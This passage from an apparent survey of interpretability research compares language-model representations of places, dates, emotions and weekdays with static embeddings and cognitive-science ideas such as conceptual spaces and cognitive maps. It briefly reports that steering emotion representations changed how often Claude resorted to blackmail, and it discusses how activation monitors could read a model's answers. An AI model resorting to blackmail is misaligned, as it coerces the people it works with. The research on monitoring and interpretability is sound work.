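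Within countries, predicted and real latitudes had a correlation of 0.35 for Llama 2's probe and 0.06 for GloVe's. For longitude, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.05. Within centuries, no correlation in this comparison was above 0.12, so the probes recovered almost nothing of the order in which people from the same century died.

The correlations for places understate what Llama 2 encodes, because getting the details within each country right does little to reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, so Llama 2 encodes some detailed geography that those vectors lack. For dates,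 the same procedure left almost nothing.

Another test was to train the probes without one continent and then measure how well they located places there. All the representations failed, with overall scores below zero. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the Llama 2 probe's median error for longitude there was 152 degrees, nearly halfway round the world. The test is harsh because the remaining continents offer few examples of western longitudes. Leaving out a period of history reduced accuracy less. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years, about the same as when the training data included their period.

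A representation that sorts places by country more reliably than it orders them within countries is somewhat like human memory as Stevens and Coupe describe it. Their account suggests a testable prediction that a probe should wrongly place Reno east of San Diego. But a probe on static embeddings might make the same error, because "Reno" presumably appears near other words about Nevada. The error would support the comparison with human memory only if it were larger in the language model than in the static embeddings.

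Cognitive science's clearer contribution is a control. The early work on maps in text showed that associations between words could explain such findings, regardless of how people remember places.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz extended the comparison to claims about models' internal states, some of which come up in debates about whether AI systems could suffer. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg reported that they could predict whether a sentence describes pain from the activations of 25 open models. They averaged the activations for painful situations, such as a knife slicing into a finger, and subtracted the average for other situations, such as hearing footsteps approach.

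Given a random sentence about pain and a random control, static embeddings ranked the pain sentence higher 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for language models and about 73% for keyword counting. Language models were much better than static embeddings at distinguishing pain from intense pleasant experiences, but both showed about the same overlap between pain and fear.

In the second study, on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories in which a character feels an emotion. They banned the emotion's name and its synonyms so that their probes would have to detect more than a word. They had not released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written under the same instructions. Static embeddings identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51% of new stories, compared with 11% for always choosing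 the most common emotion. A story without the word "desperate" can still mention an arrest, a lost job and a departing wife, and those words often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

These results weaken the evidence from probes, but they do not show that models lack such states. Both studies also found that steering the representations changed the models' behaviour, including how often Claude resorted to blackmail. Static embeddings cannot explain those findings because they have no behaviour to change. Safety researchers who want to monitor a model for desperation therefore have more reason to rely on the steering results than on a probe's accuracy.

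### How text produces circles, curves and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why static embeddings contain such structure. They define the strength of association between two words as how much more often the words appear near each other than their separate frequencies would predict. Their main assumption is that, for words that name times or places, this strength depends only on the distance between those times or places. For example, February and March should be as strongly associated as September and October.

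In an invented example, each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the theory, word embeddings learn vectors that reproduce such a table. Multiplying two seasons' matching coordinates and adding the results should give their association. To find these coordinates, we look for eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only in size when multiplied by the table. One is 1, 0, −1, 0, which is positive for spring and negative for autumn. Multiplying it by the spring row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0, −0.8 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The table has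 four such patterns.

| Spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

We scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives one coordinate for each season. The first pattern gives every season the same value, 0.74, so it does not separate them. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues put spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). These points lie on a circle in the order of the year. The eigenvalues are equal because the year has no special starting point, so a wave that peaks in spring is as strong as one that peaks in summer.

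The last pattern puts spring and autumn 0.22 to one side of the circle's plane, and summer and winter 0.22 to the other. Together, the coordinates reproduce the table. For spring and summer, for example, the first coordinate contributes 0.55, the circle contributes 0 and the last coordinate contributes −0.05, which add up to 0.5.

For larger sets of words, such as the 12 months, faster waves add smaller ripples to the circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so their main patterns form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, more closely as the probe uses more waves. A successful probe for dates therefore does not prove that a network has a single direction devoted to time.

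For maps, the waves run in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns to expect if the association between two US states depended only on the distance between their centres. The strongest patterns in word embeddings and in a language model looked similar to the calculated ones, with values that changed gradually across the country.

The structure also comes from associations with words that are not on the map or circle. The researchers removed every association between two months from statistics of Wikipedia text and still found the months in a circle in the right order. They left May out of this analysis. The order survived because the months' associations with other words vary by season. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Highly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were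 not.

The theory concerns static embeddings, but language models also use context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when a prompt made clear that it meant the month, the circle of months in a language model became rounder from layer to layer. The assumption about distance also has limits. Barenholtz's results suggest that countries strongly affect how people write about places, but the US map contains no national borders.

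If the theory is broadly right, a circle or map in a language model is weak evidence that the model thinks about time or space as people do. The model may have learned the arrangement because texts about nearby times and places use similar words. Finding the arrangement also doesn't show whether the model uses it, for instance by calculating with the circle of weekdays.

### Date reasoning, moved objects and the night sky

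If models with a clearer time axis reason better about dates, that would suggest the axis matters. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 15,000 questions in five languages. Models had to add or subtract days, convert between time zones and decide which of two events came first. The researchers also measured how well linear probes could read days, months and years from the models' activations.

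Models with a clearer time axis answered more accurately in English and Chinese, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. In Hausa, the bigger obstacle seemed to be how models split dates into tokens. For example, one model broke the month name "Oktoba" into three pieces.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Better training could improve both a model's time axis and its answers without the axis causing the improvement. Oddly, Qwen 3 14B answered only 19% of the English questions correctly, while the smaller Qwen 3 4B answered 55%, so the test may have measured more than skill with dates. The researchers did not intervene on the axis, so we don't yet know whether the models use it to answer the questions.

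In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) intervened on a language model's activations, using short invented scenes rather than real geography. They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. They then added one of these directions to the activation at the end of the description and asked the model where the object was.

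The answer matched the new direction in 74% of 600 trials. Steering worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The failures fit the geometry of the full activation space, where the directions for "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, as on a map, but those for "in front" and "behind" were almost at right angles.

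Even the successes may not show that the model moved the cup in an internal scene. The researchers changed the activation just before the model answered, and counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word. Adding the direction for "above" may simply have made that word more likely. A stronger test would check whether the model also draws inferences from the move. If the cup is now above a shelf and the shelf is above a book, the model should also place the cup above the book.

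Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models. They prompted the models with 25 phrases about nearness, such as "the closest constellation to X is", replacing X with the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear probe trained on all but one object could place the remaining one on a sphere. The probe's lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees, depending on the model. The researchers found no sign of the seam that a flat star chart would have where the coordinates jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

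That error is roughly the radius of a typical constellation (10 to 15 degrees), so this map may also be better for finding a star's region than its exact position. The map also depended on the question, and the sphere vanished from the strongest patterns in the activations with phrases such as "the temperature of X is". One explanation is that neighbouring stars have similar answers to questions about what is nearby, so the model predicts similar next words for them. Enough of these local similarities could produce a sphere even if the model never uses a map of the whole sky.

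Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the sphere, and they leave open what it is for and whether co-occurrence explains it. One of the seven models, gpt-oss-120b, was an exception. Its activations showed much less of a sphere, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for coordinates. This suggests that a model can give accurate positions without the sphere. Anyone who judged this model only by looking for a map in its activations would have greatly underestimated how accurately it could place the objects.

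## The circle of weekdays and months, and whether the model uses it

Several language models represent the days of the week in a clear ring, and the months in another. A model might answer "What is six months after August?" by moving halfway round the ring of months. In 2026 three groups tested ideas of this kind on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group steered the model smoothly around the ring. Another found that the model answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, and the third found seven separate states instead of the expected continuous ring.

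### Similarity as distance

Psychologists and philosophers have long described concepts as occupying a space in which similar things lie close together. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard argued that when people and animals learn something about one thing, their tendency to extend it to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two. If half of them extend it to something one step away, about a quarter should extend it to something two steps away.

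The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on this idea in his 2000 book *Conceptual Spaces*. Hues, for example, form a circle on which orange lies between red and yellow. Each colour word covers a region of the circle, and points near a border still represent meaningful colours, such as reddish orange.

If the days of the week form a circle too, people should mostly confuse neighbouring days. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (*Mental Representations of Weekdays*, 2015) asked 502 people during an ordinary working week what day it felt like, and 37.5% named the wrong one. About 74% of the wrong answers were the day before or the day after, 16% were two days off and 10% were three days off. Random errors would have put a third in each group.

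However, people do not experience the week as an even circle. Of the people asked on a Tuesday, 66% said it felt like another day, compared with 25% of those asked on a Monday and 20% on a Sunday. Ellis and colleagues found that students took about 0.6 seconds to say what day it was on Mondays and Fridays, and 1.4 seconds on Wednesdays. Students also had fewer associations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which appear less often in books and on web pages. In a week with a public holiday on Monday, 59% of the wrong answers were the previous day. So people's sense of the week depends on work and weekends as well as the calendar.

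The survey asked about a feeling, and in the timed test none of the 65 students named the wrong day, although two could not answer. The results are therefore better evidence of which days seem alike than of what day people believe it is.

### How the ring came to light

Many interpretability researchers had assumed that models represent each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need at least two. They count a pair of coordinates as a single two-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. A ring passes this test. A day at the far right of the ring must be about halfway up, so its horizontal position carries information about its vertical one.

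They searched with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few components. An autoencoder tends to need many overlapping components to cover a ring, so they grouped components that pointed in similar directions and plotted what each group encoded. In GPT-2 they found the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for how hard a group is to split. Mistral 7B also had rings of days and months.

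Tiny networks trained on clock-style arithmetic calculate with circles, so it was natural to guess that a model answers calendar questions by rotating around the ring of weekdays or months.

Engels and colleagues tested whether larger models use their rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the rings but completed only 8 and 10, so having a ring is not enough for a model to do the task.

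The researchers then intervened on Mistral and Llama at the token for the day or month. They moved the activation to the position of another day or month on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

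These experiments show that the models use the ring to identify the day or month, but not that they add by rotating around it. A model that found August on the ring, converted it to the number 8 and added 6 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also used the ring to test whether the shape of a representation matters for steering. They drew on the idea of conceptual spaces and asked whether a model's answers have the same geometry as its activations. They gave 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" to Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point for each day, and drew a smooth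 closed curve through the seven points.

They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and spreads most of the rest over nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday. Each answer is therefore a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. For two such lists *p* and *q*, the researchers used the distance

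√(½ Σ(√*p* − √*q*)²),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose that a model always gives the right day 90% and each neighbour 5%. The distance is then 0.76 for days next to each other, 0.97 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart. The shared probability is enough to arrange the outputs in a ring, but this direct distance hardly distinguishes the larger gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore added up small steps along the curve.

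Distances along the activation curve had a correlation with distances along the output curve of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were lower, at 0.89 and 0.53. Straight lines understate the larger gaps. On a perfect circle with a radius of 1, days one, two and three apart are separated by 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 along the circle, but by 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 in a straight line.

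Part of the match comes from how the researchers measured it. Both curves pass through the days in calendar order, so the distance between two days along either curve has to grow with the number of days between them. The calendar order of both sets of points is informative, but the correlation of 0.99 adds little to that.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's answers at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

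On a perfect ring of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside and comes within 0.22 of the centre. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day only for the middle 29% of the line, and that whole stretch lies within 0.36 of the centre, far from the typical activation for any day. Along the ring itself, Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for two-thirds of the way.

Over a whole path, straight-line steering took the outputs about three times as far from the curve of ordinary answers as steering along the activation curve did. The comparison is slightly unequal because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. The rest of the activation may contain details of the question that help keep the answers normal, so the shape of the path may not explain the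 whole difference.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a smooth sequence of outputs, using a computer to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and ended much closer to the curve. The paths it found scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for straight lines, where 1 is a perfect match. The search had no instruction to follow the curve, so this supports the claim that the curve itself matters.

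### August plus six makes fourteen

Steering at layer 28 changes an answer that the model has already computed. To study how the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, as well as plain sums such as 6 + 8.

The model's mistakes are already evidence against rotation, because its accuracy depended on whether the answer ran past December. A ring has no beginning, so three months after November should be as easy as three months after June. With the months numbered from 1 to 12, the model was right every time when the starting month plus the number of months to add came to 12 or less. It was right 68% of the time for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% of the time for higher totals.

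To find where the model combines the two numbers, the researchers looked for a small set of directions in the last token's activation, eight for months, whose contents they could swap between questions with predictable results. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Just before the feed-forward step in layer 18, they could swap either the starting point or the number of steps, and the model gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time in all three calendar tasks. Immediately after that step, swapping the month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the whole answer now worked, so the feed-forward step had evidently combined the two numbers.

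The researchers found no ring of months at that point. Their probes detected a ring at the month's own token in layers throughout the model, but could not reliably detect one at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most, so they may have missed a fainter ring.

The results of swaps between calendar questions and plain sums are harder to reconcile with rotation. Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of layer 18 while the model processed "6 + 8 =" and inserted them into a question about months. If the swap works, the model answers "February", because 14 is two more than 12. For months, the swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. They worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks.

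The reverse swap reveals the total before the model turns it into a month. When the researchers inserted the contents from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, more than 60% of its answers were either the expected total or that total plus 100. The extra hundred may appear because calendar questions never require the model to keep track of hundreds. The swap never made the name of a month more likely. Questions whose totals were 3 and 15 also led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March.

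This method also showed that in many of the model's mistakes, it adds correctly but fails to convert the total to a month. For example, Llama gets the wrong answer for twenty months after October, which is June, but the swap shows that it had computed the correct total of 30 (10 + 20). Among the months questions that the model answered incorrectly, 63% of the swaps revealed the correct total.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, or single units, in the feed-forward step of layer 18. These are about 0.2% of the units in that step. The researchers first switched off these 28, then switched off all the others in that step instead.

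| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons off | Only the 28 neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Plain addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, like the circles that models use for ordinary numbers. None repeats every 7 or 12. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. This error comes from a fault in base-10 addition, though a safety team might mistake it for a sign of a circular conceptual space.

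The evidence is less clear for weekdays, perhaps because people do not agree on which day comes first. In the swaps, Monday behaved like 5 instead of 1, and in another experiment the results fitted best with Saturday as 0. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

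A curve drawn through seven points, one for each weekday, looks continuous whatever lies between them. On a colour circle, the points between red and yellow stand for real hues, but it is less obvious what a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would stand for. It could be a time of day, with midnight halfway between the two. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. The point could also represent uncertainty about which day it is.

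Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both ideas in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They first measured how sensitive the model is to small pushes at different points on the ring. Earlier studies had found that a small push to an ordinary activation has little effect on later layers, while the same push has more effect in parts of the space the model does not normally use. If the model normally used the whole ring, sensitivity should be low all the way round.

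They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation at the weekday around the ring in layer 2, and measured the effect in layer 28. Equal steps around the ring changed the later activation less near a day than between days, so sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day. These low points also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

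The strength of this pattern depends on the direction of the push. When the push was along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL only 1.3 times. When all directions were counted, the ratios fell to 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate that an activation occurs in normal use.

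The test with time of day is easier to interpret. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved the activation around the ring by no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the hour did. Of the variation due to the hour, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring.

To see whether the small movement mattered, the researchers used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's expected hour. If the ring represented continuous time, moving the activation halfway to the next day should have changed the expected hour by many hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size in a direction off the ring, calculated from the difference between late and early times, moved the expected hour 1.8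 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day at the weekday's token, but in a different direction from the ring.

To test uncertainty, they wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. Each activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre, whereas a continuous ring would suggest that an even split puts it midway between the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay on that day's spoke. The two groups were harder to separate for neighbouring days, whose spokes are close together.

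Averages can hide this pattern. If half of the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average may fall near Tuesday, even though none of them is there. A researcher who plotted only the averages would see a smooth path around the ring.

Wurgaft and colleagues report a result for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, that also suggests uncertainty lies off the ring. They asked the model about longer intervals, up to 20 days, which made it less sure of its answer. The activations for each range of intervals formed a separate ring, and together the rings resembled a curved cylinder.

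Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for points between the days in 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The activations seemed to fill the gaps because the preceding text moved the whole ring without rotating it. When the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt, all seven activations shifted together. After they subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters, and the typical spread within a cluster fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

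This case is close to Shea's example of a network that sorts its states into regions and responds only to which region a state falls in. The days have a circular order, but later layers respond mainly to which day an activation is near. Weekdays may be unusual in this respect, because there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work.

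### How the three results fit together

The three studies looked at different places in the model, and most of the conflict disappears when we compare the places.

| Place in Llama-3.1-8B | What researchers found | What happens when they change it |
|---|---|---|
| The weekday's own token, layer 2 | Seven states arranged in a ring | Later activations change in steps, with little change near each day |
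| The last token, layer 18 | The total of the two numbers, in base 10 | The model converts the new total to a day or month |
| The last token, layer 28 | A ring of answers | Probability passes smoothly from one day to the next |

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the contrast between the first and last rows by repeating their test on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the weekday's token changed the outputs in steps, while steering at the last token in layer 28 changed them smoothly. The token where steering works also changes at about the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. Steering at the weekday's token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never did by layer 22. Steering at the last token had no effect before layer 18, but gave the intended answer 83% of the time by layer 31. Llama thus seems to read the day from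 one ring, add without using a ring, and place the answer on another ring.

There is still disagreement about what the curve means. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the rings in activations and outputs as reflecting the same conceptual structure. But a smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence for a continuous concept, because so few layers remain that the activation's position translates almost directly into probabilities. An activation midway between Friday and Saturday can split the probability between them even if it corresponds to nothing the model represents without intervention.

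Steering a model along the curve instead of a straight line helps only at the points along the way. Both methods end at the typical activation for Friday, and inserting that activation is enough to make the model answer "Friday" instead of "Tuesday". The path matters when developers steer only partway, as they often do to adjust a tendency without pushing it to an extreme. At half strength, a straight line may produce an unrelated answer even if it works at full strength. The curve avoids this in layers near the output, but in early layers the model may not respond to a half-step at all.

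A monitor can use the ring at the weekday's token to detect which day the text is about, and the ring at the last token to detect which answer the model is about to give, but neither ring shows the calculation. In the question about twenty months after October, a monitor reading the ring at the last token could detect that the answer was wrong, but only a probe for numbers around layer 18 could detect that the model had added correctly. A monitor should also allow for shifts caused by the surrounding text, and should not interpret a point between two days as uncertainty about which one is meant.

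Conceptual spaces are a moderately good analogy here. Language models contain the ring, but co-occurrence statistics in ordinary text are enough to produce a ring of months in static word embeddings. Models use the ring to identify the day, though Llama does not appear to use it to calculate. The theory correctly predicts that a model will give some probability to neighbouring days, but it does not predict the trouble with answers that run past December. Llama's weekdays are spaced fairly evenly around the ring, with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees where perfectly even spacing would give 51, even though the blurring of midweek days in people might suggest that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would be bunched together.

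Psychology also contributed little to the discovery of the ring, which came from a search of unlabelled components and earlier work on small networks. It contributed more to the steering study, where the idea that similarity should shape behaviour led the researchers to look for a ring in the outputs.

The curve may be more meaningful for quantities that are continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and its activations for the car's position also lay along a curve. Steering the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering them in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

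The traits that safety researchers most want to steer are harder than either case. The researchers drew the curve for weekdays using the known days and their order, and the model's answers were themselves days. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has no agreed list of values to arrange, and it shows up across whole replies instead of in the next word. Researchers who found a curve for it would still have to check, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays, whether the points between their examples correspond to anything the model does on its own.

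## Cognitive maps and models trained on routes

A visitor who can walk from the station to a hotel may know only a list of turns, or may know how the streets fit together. The difference doesn't show until a street is closed and the visitor has to find another way. Edward Tolman's theory of cognitive maps is based on this distinction, and researchers have since used detours to test language models trained on routes. Some of these models give almost perfect directions on ordinary trips but fail when a detour is required.

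### Rats, shortcuts and a maze that rarely works

Many behaviourists of the 1940s thought a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses, in which each corner triggers the next turn. Tolman argued that rats also learn where places lie in relation to one another. Part of his evidence was that rats which had wandered through a maze without reward quickly found the shortest route once food appeared.

Changing the maze after training separates the two accounts. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned such tests into written puzzles and gave them to GPT-4 and seven other models in 2023. In one puzzle, a lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. The model then learns that room 3 now leads to room 6, and room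 4 to room 5. Someone who remembers only that room 2 led to the most money will choose it again, but someone who knows the layout can combine the old and new connections to work out that room 1 now leads to the $50. The models did well in simple layouts, but in others they used connections that did not exist or went round in circles.

Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps made a shortcut test famous. He and two colleagues had trained 56 rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a bent path to food. They then blocked the alley and added 18 new paths radiating from the table. A rat that repeated its old response should have taken a path beside the blocked alley. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that pointed at the food, and no more than 17% took any other single path.

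Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original. The shortcut was the favourite in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% the animals or people preferred a path beside the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Nothing about the original experiment fully explains why its rats did so well. Critics have often pointed to a lamp behind the food, which the rats could have approached, but rats in later experiments rarely followed the lamp when researchers moved it.

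The maze is therefore poor evidence for cognitive maps, though other evidence exists. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along straight routes they had apparently never taken, although they may have used a landmark the researchers missed.

### Place cells, grid cells and human navigation

Brain recordings did more than maze experiments to establish the idea of cognitive maps. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, so the active cells indicate where the animal is. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The discovery of both kinds of cell earned the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

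These cells show that the brain keeps track of position, but not that an animal can work out a new shortcut. Place cells may also switch to a different pattern when the shape of a space changes, and Duvelle and Grieves suggest that animals facing 18 new paths may be lost. In one version of the maze, rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training took the shortcut less often than healthy rats, but those damaged after training took it as often as healthy rats. The second result is hard to explain if the hippocampus was supplying a map when the rats chose.

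People do no better in this maze. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had 60 people wearing headsets walk through a virtual copy of it. Without a light above the goal, one person out of 20 took the path that led straight to it, and seven took a path beside the blocked one. With the light, four out of 20 took the direct path. But the people who had seen the steady light pointed towards the goal no more accurately than the others. So people can know roughly where a place is without using that knowledge to choose a path.

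Researchers disagree about how map-like this knowledge is. Some hold that people automatically build a layout of any new place they explore. Wilson and Wilson's results count against this, as do the inconsistent distance judgements that led Barbara Tversky to doubt that people have one coherent map of a place. But Wilson and Wilson's virtual maze had high walls and people walked the route only seven times, so their results do not rule out better maps of familiar towns.

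### Taxi routes and an impossible Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never saw the map. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

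All three models seemed to have learned the city. On trips that were not in their training data, 96 to 99% of their routes were possible on the real streets, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest available. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal. A linear probe, like those used to find city coordinates, identified the current intersection from the models' activations in 91 to 99% of cases.

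However, legal next moves can be very weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, in which the only illegal move is to use a full column. A program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board's state, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes arrive at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are possible from there. A model that tracks its place on a map should treat the two routes alike. The shortest-route model did so for 10% of the intersections and destinations tested, the traffic model for 5% and the random-walk model for 50%.

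Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a model's directions. They placed the intersections in their true positions and had the model generate routes for 6,400 pairs of start and destination. A program traced each route along real streets for as long as it could. When no real street fitted the next direction, the program added one, within limits on the street's length and on how many streets could meet at one point. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional mistakes do not explain these streets, because when the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes, as often as the model made mistakes, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

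Forcing the model to take detours showed when these faults mattered. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal direction that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
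| Shortest in simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each token, roughly a third of trips would include one, because the shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid. After a detour, the directions so far no longer form the start of any shortest route, and the model had never seen such a sequence.

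The random-walk model had the most training data, but quantity alone probably does not explain its success. The traffic model was the same size as the random-walk model and learned from about a third as many routes, 31 million, yet it coped worse than the shortest-route model, which learned from under 3 million. Random walks include wrong turns and backtracking that efficient routes leave out. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly.

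The map drawn from the random-walk model also contained impossible streets, yet the model handled detours except when they were most frequent. The map partly reflects the program that drew it, since a model's directions need not fit any single map. It is good evidence that the model's knowledge was inconsistent, but it doesn't reliably show how often the model would fail.

### Exploring a grid or planning a path through it

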